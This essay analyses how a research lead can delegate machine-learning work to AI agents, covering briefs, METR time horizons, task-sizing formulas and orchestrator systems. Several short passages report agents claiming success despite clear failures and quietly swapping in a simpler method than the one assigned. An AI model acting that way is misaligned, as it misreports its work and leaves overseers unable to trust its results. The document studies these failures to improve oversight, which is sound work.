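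### What agents don't know

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents turn a machine learning idea into a finished paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted at a conference requiring AI systems as first authors.

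The agents lacked knowledge that experienced researchers take for granted. In one attempt, they chose a task with continuous controls and a baseline model designed for discrete inputs. They also tested a hypothesis even though their baseline scored 95% below established results, which made any comparison meaningless. Even with detailed instructions, they had trouble telling which files someone would need to find a fault.

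Documentation often failed to correct the agents. They kept using an outdated command to reach their files despite current documentation and explicit instructions. In another attempt, they installed an old, unmaintained software library for the card game Hanabi. After switching to the right one, they blamed it for unrelated errors and went back. In a third, the code was so slow that it completed less than 1% of the required training steps in an hour, and the agent replaced the method it was supposed to test with a simpler one.

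The study covers four ideas and uses models from 2025, and Trehan and Chopra didn't measure how often each problem occurred or test their remedies separately. Newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes. But a planner can't assume that an executor will act on a fact just because it is in the brief, so she also needs to check that it acted on the important ones.

NVIDIA describes a more recent success in which Codex, running on GPT 5.5, set up the company's reinforcement learning software, built a task in which a small model counts coloured stars, and used the software to raise the model's accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%. NVIDIA warns, however, that Codex doesn't automatically have information about a team's conventions, such as where checkpoints belong or which metrics are authoritative. It may also lose track of the goal after a long session.

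NVIDIA therefore gave the agent three instruction files. One explains where to keep large files and how to handle passwords and other secrets. Another makes the agent keep a diary of its goals, decisions and progress. The third explains how to run experiments, including measuring a baseline, recording every attempt and following stopping rules. NVIDIA is promoting its own software, and one successful project with the files doesn't show how much they helped. Still, a team can easily write down this kind of knowledge once it realises that the agent needs it.

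Agents may also lack a sense of how often experiments fail. *Agon* (2026), which describes an autonomous research system, reports that agents abandon an idea after one negative result, even though a small bug is the more likely explanation. It attributes this to a lack of both experience and motivation. The Glasgow physicists had also been too quick to accept poor results until they saw how long their Russian colleague persisted. If experience is the problem, the lead can help by writing down how many failed attempts are normal.

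### A poor brief and a good one

Suppose the research lead wants an agent to train and test the first pair of small models in her plan, one for each filter. She could write:

> Train two 1B models, one on the old data and one on the filtered data, with our usual settings. Run the evals and tell me which filter is better. Let me know if anything looks odd.

An engineer who worked on the company's last model might manage with this. A new agent would have to guess which copy of the data to use, what the usual settings are and what counts as odd. It might also remove the repeated pages in the new filter's data, not knowing that the lead wants them there to imitate the large run.

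A good brief for the same unit, again with invented details, could look like this:

| Part | What the lead writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | We are deciding whether to replace our hand-written rules with the new filter for the large run. This is the first of three small comparisons. Report the results, but don't recommend a filter. |
| Inputs | Use the two prepared datasets, which contain 120 billion tokens for the rules and 12 billion for the new filter. Each is a random 1% of the pages that one filter keeps. The recipe and the frozen tests are in the project folder. |
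| Fixed choices | Train each 1-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens with the same settings. The new filter's model will see every page ten times, as it would in the large run, so don't add pages. You can choose how to schedule the jobs and fix crashes. |
| Known traps | An old cached copy of the rules dataset still contains duplicates, so check the files against the attached list. Train the rules model first. It should score about 50, and a score below 48 or above 52 probably means that the setup is wrong. The attached plots show a harmless jump in the loss and a harmful one. Two or three failed starts are normal. |
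| Stopping rule | Use at most 1,200 GPU-hours, including 200 for failed starts. Stop and ask if a fault returns after two fixes, or if you can finish only by changing the data, model or settings. |
| Evidence to return | Send every test score, the raw logs, the settings files, and a list of failed runs and changes. Include 50 answers from each model on the mathematics test. Say what you couldn't check. |

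The text-preparation engineer knew about the cached copy but hadn't mentioned it, because everyone on the team already avoids it. The lead found out by asking the engineer to read a draft of the instructions and list what a newcomer would get wrong. She then asked an agent to explain its plan before it used any of the budget. The agent planned to add fresh pages to the new filter's data, so she wrote into the instructions why the existing pages should be repeated instead. These checks can partly replace a laboratory visit, because they let the lead see what she has left out.

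She asks for raw logs because the agents in Trehan and Chopra's study often reported success despite clear failures. The agent that evaluated the experiments missed some of these failures because it relied on the written reports.

Too much direction can also hurt, as it seemed to in Anthropic's study of automated researchers. Trehan and Chopra found that naming technical details too early in a project encouraged agents to use older libraries they remembered from training. The lead's brief therefore lets the agent decide how to get the jobs running.

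### Whether agents can find the knowledge themselves

Writing all this down might be unnecessary. Much of what researchers leave out of papers is in their code, logs and chat history, and an agent can search these far faster than a new colleague can. Some teams also keep very complete records. For example, Marin logs the settings, code versions, datasets, metrics and output files of every step, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). OpenAI has seen traffic fall on an internal help channel, which may mean people now get some answers from agents.

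Records helped in the sapphire case too. The Glasgow group had spent three weeks failing to get a good measurement from a Russian crystal. Their Russian colleague then checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal wasn't as good as he had told them. With access to the notebooks, they might have saved those three weeks.

Agents can probably find many local conventions this way, such as where a team keeps its checkpoints. They will have more trouble when the records are misleading. An agent that read Marin's corrected data-preparation code would have concluded that the test questions were gone, unless it also inspected the cached files. Old scripts may also contain settings that the team has abandoned without noting why.

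Some knowledge isn't in any record the agent can search. When Trehan and Chopra asked about one of their agents' ideas, a researcher who had written an earlier paper replied that it was "one of the first things" the researcher's team had tried. In that team's experience, the method could miss fine details needed for control. Trehan and Chopra think such failed attempts rarely appear in models' training data because few people write them down.

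A controlled experiment could show how much of the knowledge missing from a brief agents can recover. Researchers would take tasks from finished projects, interview the staff to list the traps in each task, and mark which traps appear in the project's records. One group of agents would get a short brief, a second would get the same brief and access to the records, and a third would get a full brief without the records. If the second group avoided the recorded traps as often as the third, the records would be a good substitute for that part of the brief. Results on the unrecorded traps would show whether agents can also avoid traps by using general knowledge or running their own tests. To reliably tell a success rate of 60% from one of 80%, the researchers would need about 80 independent attempts in each group.

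As a much smaller test before her next brief, the lead can give an agent the project's code, logs and chat history, ask it to list the likely traps, and compare its list with the engineer's. If the agent finds the cached copy without a hint, she has some reason to trust it to find similar problems.

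## Choosing how large each delegated task should be

The research lead has to decide how much work to put in each brief. If she gives an agent a week of work at once, the agent will probably go wrong somewhere, and she may have to throw most of the work away. If she hands out ten-minute pieces, she will spend her days writing briefs and checking results. The best size depends on how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Most of the public evidence on this comes from METR's time horizons.

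### How METR fits a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its staff first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to attempt it and averaging their successful times. They then run the agent on every task several times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the current procedure uses six runs per task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, they fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

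success = 1 ÷ (1 + (s/T)^β)

Here s is the time a human takes to do the task, T is the agent's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

METR's human testers know little about a task before they start, much like a new employee or a freelancer, so someone who already knows the code could often finish a "two-hour" task much faster. METR also counts a task as long only if it is hard to split, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task rather than a thousand-hour one.

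### The latest figures and where they become unreliable

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR (2026) then moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the model's 50% estimate by about 11%.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that figure. To fit the curve well, METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it solves. As Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so little was left to set an upper limit on the estimate. Many of the human times are also guesses, and only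 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times. Claude Mythos Preview then reached the suite's own upper limit of about 16 hours.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary, reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same article, the length of task that the best models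 can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The lead shouldn't copy a time horizon from a benchmark into her plan. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on in-house tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, and part of the gap arises because METR timed people who were new to the task. But even a much smaller gap would change how the lead divides her work, so she needs a horizon measured on her own kind of task.

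### Ord's constant-hazard model

A planner also needs to know how success changes at lengths other than the horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple rule. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If it is constant, success falls like the radioactivity of a decaying sample:

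success = 2^(−s/T)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds on half of one-day tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-day tasks. We would expect this if a task were a long chain of steps, the agent had to get every step right, and it rarely recovered from a mistake.

Setting success to 0.8 in the formula also gives the 80% horizon, s = T × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32T. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured horizons of 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise.

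Ord's formula fits Opus 4.5 much worse. The model's 80% horizon is 27 minutes and its 50% horizon is 289 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09, whereas the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The table compares the formula with a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through both published points.

| Task length | Success by Ord's formula | Success by a curve through both points |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
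| 1 hour | 87% | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 43% |

A planner who trusted the formula would expect 13% of one-hour tasks to fail, but the curve gives 29%, so splitting long tasks into short ones would help less than she expected. OpenAI's own records show a similar pattern. Its agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Under the formula, doubling the length of a task squares its success rate, which would give 21% for the longer tasks.

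### Whether agents get safer as they go

Ord withdrew the constant hazard in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one parameter, k:

success = 2^(−(s/T)^k)

This is the original formula when k = 1. The hazard falls as a task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of 0.15T. That is closer to the figure for Opus 4.5 but still too high. Matching Opus 4.5's ratio would take a k of about 0.48, yet Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other agents. Ord was puzzled by this and suspected noise.

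A falling hazard would be a reason to prefer long units, because each new unit would start in the early period, when the risk of failure is highest. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a unit of length T, and the lead splits it into two halves that must both succeed, with no check in between. The chance stays at 50% if the hazard is constant (k = 1), drops to 40% if it falls over time (k = 0.6), and rises to 71% if it grows over time (k = 2).

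But we can't tell from the success curve which of these is true. Ord noted in 2025 that some tasks may simply be harder per minute than others. Agents keep succeeding on the easier ones at long lengths, which makes the average hazard seem to fall even if it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this explanation is possible for any curve of METR's type whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Hazards that rise within each task are also possible.

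Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard changes with task length. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding in both of two runs at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding in one run at an equally difficult two-hour task. If double successes are more common, the hazard rises with length. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For five of the strongest models on the original suite, the results suggested a rising hazard. On the newer suite, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and neither assumption can be confirmed from METR's data. Difficulty may also grow faster than human time, which would produce the same results as a rising hazard.

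The lead therefore has no good reason to assume that an agent becomes more reliable once it is well into a task. She also can't get near-certain success just by making units short, because they would have to be shorter than the time it takes to write a brief. With a 50% horizon of four hours, a 99% success rate would need units of 3.5 minutes under Ord's first formula and 12 seconds with k = 0.6.

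### The cheapest size if review catches every failure

The constant hazard is still useful for a first calculation because it is simple and lies between the two alternatives. Suppose the lead reviews every unit, catches every failure and has the agent start failed units again. Let a be the agent's cost per hour of task and r the cost of reviewing one unit. An attempt at a unit of length s costs a·s + r. It succeeds with probability 2^(−s/T), so the unit takes 2^(s/T) attempts on average. Dividing by s gives the cost per hour of finished work:

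cost = (a + r/s) × 2^(s/T)

Short units are expensive because the lead reviews so many of them, and long units because the agent repeats so much work. Simon's watchmaker faces a similar trade-off. The cost is lowest where its derivative is zero:

a·s² + r·s = r·T ÷ ln 2

If agent time is free, the first term disappears and the best unit size is s = T ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44T. A unit of that size succeeds only 37% of the time. The lead still does better by delegating large units and rejecting most of them, because a failure takes up only the time she spends on one review.

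Suppose the lead's agents have a four-hour horizon on her kind of work. We can measure both costs in hours of her time. The computing for each hour of task costs as much as 6 minutes of her time (a = 0.1), and a review takes half an hour (r = 0.5). The best task size is then about 3.4 hours, at which agents succeed 55% of the time. A 40-hour job split into tasks of this size costs the equivalent of 17.8 hours of her time. An agent given the whole job as a single task would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts.

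The exact size of each unit matters little. Two-hour units cost 11% more than the best size, and five-hour units cost 7% more. Getting the horizon badly wrong has a larger effect. If the true horizon were one hour, the best size would be about 1.2 hours, and 3.4-hour units would cost more than twice as much.

### What changes when review misses some failures

No reviewer catches everything. Suppose the lead passes all sound work but also passes a share m of failed attempts. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the share of accepted units that are sound is:

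p ÷ (p + m(1 − p))

With m = 10% and 3.4-hour units, each unit has a 93% chance of being sound. The 40-hour job needs about 12 units, so the chance that all of them are sound is about 40%. The table shows other unit sizes. Its costs are still calculated as if she catches every failure, to keep them comparable.

| Unit length | Success per attempt | Cost of the job, in hours | All units sound, 10% of failures missed | All units sound, 5% missed |
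|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 48.0 | 49% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 28.5 | 47% | 69% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 19.8 | 44% | 66% |
| 3.4 hours | 55% | 17.8 | 40% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 26.0 | 27% | 50% |

Cutting eight-hour units down to 3.4 hours makes the job both cheaper and more reliable. Below that, the lead pays a lot for very little. With one-hour units, the chance of a fully sound job is only 47%, and it can never exceed 50% however finely she cuts the work. With very small units, each one rarely fails, but there are so many that the agents still produce about seven failures in 40 hours of work. If she misses one in ten, she can expect 0.7 faulty units to get through. For a job of length L, the limit is:

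highest chance that every unit is sound = 2^(−mL/T)

Only better checking or a better agent can raise this limit. Even with the smallest possible units, a 90% chance of a fully sound job requires the lead to miss no more than 1.5% of failures.

One-hour units with a single review take about 28 hours. In almost the same time, she could keep the 3.4-hour units and have every attempt reviewed twice. If each reviewer independently misses 10% of failures, only 1% get past both, and the chance that every unit is sound rises from 40% to 91%. The gain would be much smaller if the two reviewers tended to miss the same failures.

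Very small units do make sense when checking takes little effort and is almost perfect, as when language models completed a million-step puzzle by voting on each move. They might also help if people review short work more accurately. If cutting the units to one hour halved the share of failures that the lead missed, the chance of a fully sound job would rise to 69%. However, Ought's judges often overlooked missing evidence when they saw only one step of an argument, so smaller pieces can make a fault harder to see.

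### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Real agents' results on the same task are much more consistent than that. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on that last third. Its overall success rate is then 50%, but a second attempt after one failure has only a 17% chance of success, and a third attempt after two failures has a 10% chance. Zhao cites similar evidence from Nguyen and Fithian, who found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A failed unit is therefore probably harder than the lead thought, or its brief is missing something.

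Failures in different units can also share a cause. If ten agents all use the old cached copy of the data, all ten units will be wrong, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the copy will pass them. Shared causes can make a job with no faults more likely than the formula implies, because the faults are concentrated in fewer jobs. But when something does go wrong, the team has to repeat far more work.

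Writing briefs also takes time. If the lead spends half an hour writing a brief for each unit and reuses it for later attempts at that unit, the most efficient size in her example grows from 3.4 to about 4.5 hours. A brief she can reuse for many similar units, such as the batches of 200 removed pages, adds almost no time per unit.

The formula's largest omission is coupling. It assumes that the job is finished once every unit is sound, but coupled parts, such as the filter and the training recipe, can each be sound and still not work together. Splitting the job into smaller units makes this worse, because each new boundary is another place where executors can make incompatible choices.

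### A sizing rule and its warning signs

A reasonable rule is to start with units between half the agent's 50% horizon and the full horizon, measured on similar work by the same team. In the example, any unit size in this range keeps the total cost within about 11% of the minimum. The lead can then move each boundary to the nearest point where she can easily check the result, such as after a dataset is built but before anyone trains on it. Strongly coupled work should stay in one unit even if that makes the unit longer than the rule allows. If the unit is too long for an agent, a person should keep it and delegate only the separable parts.

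If a unit fails, the lead should allow at most one more attempt before changing the unit or its brief. Once her units are down to about half the horizon, extra effort is usually better spent on review than on splitting them further.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A second attempt fails in the same way as the first | The unit is too hard, or the brief lacks a fact | Find the step that fails, then split the unit there or correct the brief |
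| Almost everything passes, and briefing and review take most of the lead's time | The units are too small | Join neighbouring units |
| Units pass review but fail when combined | The boundary cuts through a coupling | Join the two units, or test them together |
| Review rarely rejects anything, but faults turn up later | The reviewer is missing failures | Add a different kind of check |
| An agent reports success after changing the task | The unit is too long or has no clear stopping rule | Add an earlier checkpoint |

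The lead can see the success rate in her records, but not the share of failures she misses. To estimate that share, she could ask an engineer to hide known faults in 20 finished units before she reviews them. If she misses two, her best estimate is 10%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 1% to 32%. To show that she misses fewer than 1.5%, she would have to catch every one of about 200 planted faults. On a four-week project, she is therefore better off adding a second, different check than trying to prove the first is good enough.

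## Letting language models do the splitting

So far, the research lead in the web-text filter example has divided the project herself. She could instead ask a language model to list the units, write the briefs and hand them to other models. Most experiments on this idea measure whether the whole system finishes its task. That makes it hard to judge the model's plan, especially because people supplied much of the plan in several of the best-known experiments.

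### From fixed plans to orchestrators

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced a method in which the model first breaks a problem into simpler questions, then answers them one at a time, using each answer to help with the next. For example, if Ana has five books and Ben has three more, the model works out how many Ben has before it works out how many they have together. On symbol puzzles and mathematics problems, this method did significantly better than asking the model to reason step by step without a list of questions.

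This is the simplest version of planning first and then executing. Nobody revises the plan once work begins, so a mistake in an early unit spreads to every unit that depends on it. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes this weakness and cites a 2025 system, TDAG, that reduces it by replanning during the work.

In *ADaPT* (2023), the executor first tries the whole task, and the planner splits it only if the executor fails. The executor then tries each smaller task, and the planner splits any that fail again, so a stronger executor gets larger tasks. Compared with earlier methods, this raised success rates by up to 28.3 percentage points on household tasks in a text game, 27 points on simulated online shopping and 33 points on a crafting game.

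Splitting on demand also takes fewer briefs if most units succeed whole. Suppose an executor completes a whole unit with probability p, and always completes both halves if the unit is split. Splitting in advance takes two briefs. Splitting after failure takes one brief if the unit succeeds and three if it fails. The average is 3 − 2p, which is less than two when p is above one half.

With this design, the plan changes only when something fails. But in research, a unit can succeed and still produce a result that requires changing the plan. For example, an agent might correctly report that the new filter keeps half as much text as expected, and the lead would then have to redesign every later training run.

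An orchestrator is a model that divides a task, assigns the parts to other models and combines their results. Claude's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and other sources, uses one. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how it works:

1. A lead agent plans how to answer the user's question. It saves the plan outside its context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.
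2. It creates several subagents, usually three to five, and gives each a part of the question.
3. The subagents search at the same time and return their findings.
4. The lead agent decides whether it has enough. If not, it can change its strategy and create more subagents.
5. Another agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

The plan changes in the fourth step, between rounds of searching. During a round, the lead agent can't redirect a subagent that is going the wrong way, and one slow search can delay everything else. Anthropic steered the lead agent mostly through its prompt, but developers can also train an orchestrator with reinforcement learning.

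### A million steps without an error

The most extreme splitting experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models that write out the whole solution usually succeed with up to five or six disks and almost always fail with more.

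Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the system collected answers until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, since these often came from confused reasoning.

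Suppose each answer is right with probability p, errors are independent, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The chance of getting all s moves right is then:

success = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a system that took a single answer per move would have practically no chance of solving the puzzle. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and their system made every move correctly.

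Voting makes each check almost perfect, so the limit that the lead calculated for very small units doesn't apply here. But the votes must match exactly, which is easy when each position has one correct move. This is harder for a data pipeline, because two good engineers can write working versions that don't share a line of code. Even in the puzzle, the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves in each unit, because agents rarely agree on a long sequence.

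The errors also weren't fully independent, and voting can't correct a mistake that appears in most of the votes. One move needed 18 votes, and in the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues printed for it, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end.

People planned the work, deciding that each unit would be one move and choosing what each agent would pass to the next. In every prompt, they also included the strategy, which was to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn and, on the turns in between, make the only legal move with another disk. Models often suggest this strategy themselves, but the experiment didn't require them to. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to test execution separately from insight.

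An appendix describes a smaller experiment in which models did write the splits. GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and combine the answers. Other copies of the model voted for the best proposal, and the process repeated up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers it was given and about 95% of the six-digit pairs. This shows that models can choose a workable split when the problem is completely specified and has a known procedure. Voting on a research plan would be less informative, because several copies of a model could all leave out the same experiment.

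### When several agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked independently and whose answers the system simply joined, agents with an orchestrator, agents that debated as equals, and agents that had an orchestrator but could also message each other directly. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. One model was missing from two benchmarks. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same overall computing budget.

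| Benchmark | One agent's success rate | Relative change with an orchestrator | Range across the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% to +81% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | −19% to +2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70% to −39% |

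Across all the benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%. The financial tasks divided well because one agent could follow regulatory news while others read company filings or studied a firm's operations. The steps in the crafting tasks, however, had to happen in order.

Kim and colleagues traced one crafting task, making a diorite wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks of diorite on the crafting grid and made the wall, all in three turns. The orchestrator split the same task among three agents, one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to do the crafting. Only the third was needed, because looking up the recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The other two used tokens on messages.

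The order of the steps may not fully explain the poor crafting results. Kim and colleagues also argue that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Single agents were above that level on crafting and below it on financial analysis, so either explanation fits those two benchmarks. A low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that adding an orchestrator will help, because it didn't help with command-line tasks or web browsing.

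The statistical support for this ceiling is less clear than the researchers suggest when they call it their most robust finding. The coefficient that passes both of their strictest checks shows only that teams do well on tasks where a single agent does well. The coefficient for the ceiling itself, which combines the single agent's score with the number of agents, misses the usual threshold for significance in both checks. The 45% level did fit 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs for software and command-line work, though each pair was scored on only 20 tasks.

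Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model that picked the best design for 87% of the combinations they held back. These came from the same six benchmarks the model was fitted on, and it predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark left out of the fitting. The lead therefore can't rely on it for a machine learning project, since none of the six benchmarks involved one.

Other evidence suggests that splitting up work can sometimes help even when the steps must be done in order. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) tested a multi-agent system that operates a phone, where most tasks also have steps that must be done in order. Replacing the agents with a single one, while keeping nearly everything else the same, lowered the success rate from about 79% to 53%. Removing any one of six other components changed the success rate by at most 3.3 percentage points.

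### How much of the gain comes from spending more

Anthropic tested its research system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents. The system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal evaluation. For example, it found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by giving parts of the list to different subagents. The single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

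The team also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem.

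Kim and colleagues' results fit this conclusion, since an orchestrator made almost no difference to web browsing when budgets were equal. The two studies used different questions and models, so we can't subtract one result from the other. But they suggest that a good part of Anthropic's gain came from the larger budget, and that the lead should also compare an orchestrator with a single agent that has the same budget. The large gain in financial analysis came without a larger budget, so dividing the work can help by itself.

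An orchestrator can also save time. Anthropic says that running subagents and their tools in parallel cut the time needed to answer complex questions by up to 90%. The lead has only four weeks, so she might pay more to get an answer sooner.

However, coordination takes up more of the work as teams grow. In Kim and colleagues' study, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a team with an orchestrator took 27.7. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also finds that token efficiency didn't change in proportion to the number of agents, and suggests that a clear structure for communication helps control the overhead.

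People did some of the planning in Anthropic's system too. Early versions created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, so the engineers wrote rules into the lead agent's prompt. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent and three to ten tool calls, a direct comparison may take two to four subagents, and complex research may take more than ten. The 90.2% gain therefore doesn't measure how well the model would have planned without the rules. Anthropic also thought most coding work had fewer parts that could run in parallel than research, and that agents weren't yet good at coordinating in real time. Both judgments date from June 2025, and newer models may coordinate better.

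### An orchestrator for machine learning research

In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an orchestrator for work much closer to the lead's. Their system, AiScientist, receives a research paper or a competition task and has 24 hours and one processor to build a working machine learning system.

The orchestrator can call on specialist agents that read the paper, prioritize tasks, write code and run experiments, as well as a general helper. The prioritization specialist ranks tasks by dependency, likely impact and feasibility, then saves the list to a shared folder. All the agents work from files in that folder. Old versions of the plan are kept when new ones replace them. The logs of code changes and experiments are append-only. The orchestrator sees short summaries and an index of the files.

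The plan can change after every experiment. If a run fails or misses its target, the experiment specialist records the result and a diagnosis. The orchestrator can then assign a code fix, a data change or another run, or send the work back to the reading stage if an early assumption was wrong. In one competition task, detecting insults in text, AiScientist ran 74 rounds of experiments over 23 hours. Its validation score rose from 0.903 to 0.982 over 18 improvements.

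Chen and colleagues used two benchmarks. On PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers without the original code, and each attempt gets a score out of 100. MLE-Bench Lite has 22 competition tasks and measures how often the agent would have won a medal. The table compares AiScientist with the strongest other system the researchers ran on the same model. That system was different for each benchmark.

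| System | Model | PaperBench score | Cost per paper | Tasks with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiScientist | Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5 | $15.67 | 81.8% |
| Strongest alternative | Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6 | $27.44 | 77.3% |
| AiScientist | GLM-5 | 33.7 | $12.20 | 81.8% |
| Strongest alternative | GLM-5 | 22.6 | $4.90 | 65.2% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 29.5 | $33.05 | 68.2% |

AiScientist did better than the alternatives with both models, though with GLM-5 it cost 2.5 times as much per paper as the next best system. Codex used a different model and different software, so its row doesn't isolate the effect of the orchestrator.

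Removing the shared-file system from the GLM-5 version lowered its PaperBench score by 6.4 points and reduced the share of tasks with a medal from 82% to 50%. The agents could still produce a first working version, but they improved it much less afterwards. Without this written record, AiScientist lost more than half of its 11-point PaperBench lead over the simpler agent. The remaining 4.7 points may come partly from dividing the work among specialists. In *CLEAR*, Cheng (2026) similarly argues that success in this kind of work depends on whether an agent can maintain a consistent account of what it should build.

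AiScientist is evidence that a model can order tasks and revise the order as results arrive. It is weaker evidence that a model can choose how to divide the work, because people fixed the specialist roles and decided which files each role would write. PaperBench and MLE-Bench Lite also specify the target result, so the orchestrator never had to formulate the question.

### Model-written and human-written plans

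The most direct way to judge how well a model splits a task is to compare its plan with a person's. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) did this for 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid. A person wrote the correct subgoals for each task, and Qwen 2.5, a small model with 14 billion parameters, wrote its own. On average, the model's plans had eight subgoals and covered 54.8% of the person's subgoals in the right order.

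The scoring was crude because it counted a subgoal as covered if the model's version contained at least half of the subgoal's main words. "Unlock the door" and "use the key on the exit" could mean the same thing but would not match. Much larger models would probably do better, so the figure is weak evidence about current frontier models.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compares plans for tasks on websites more carefully. A language model matches each step in a human-written plan to the steps in a model-written one, and counts how many are fully present, partly present or missing. It also counts the steps that the model-written plan splits more finely, and those that match nothing in the human-written plan. A planner can use these counts to tell a plan with gaps from one that is just more detailed. But even a perfect match shows only that the two plans agree, and a model could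 find a better plan than the person's.

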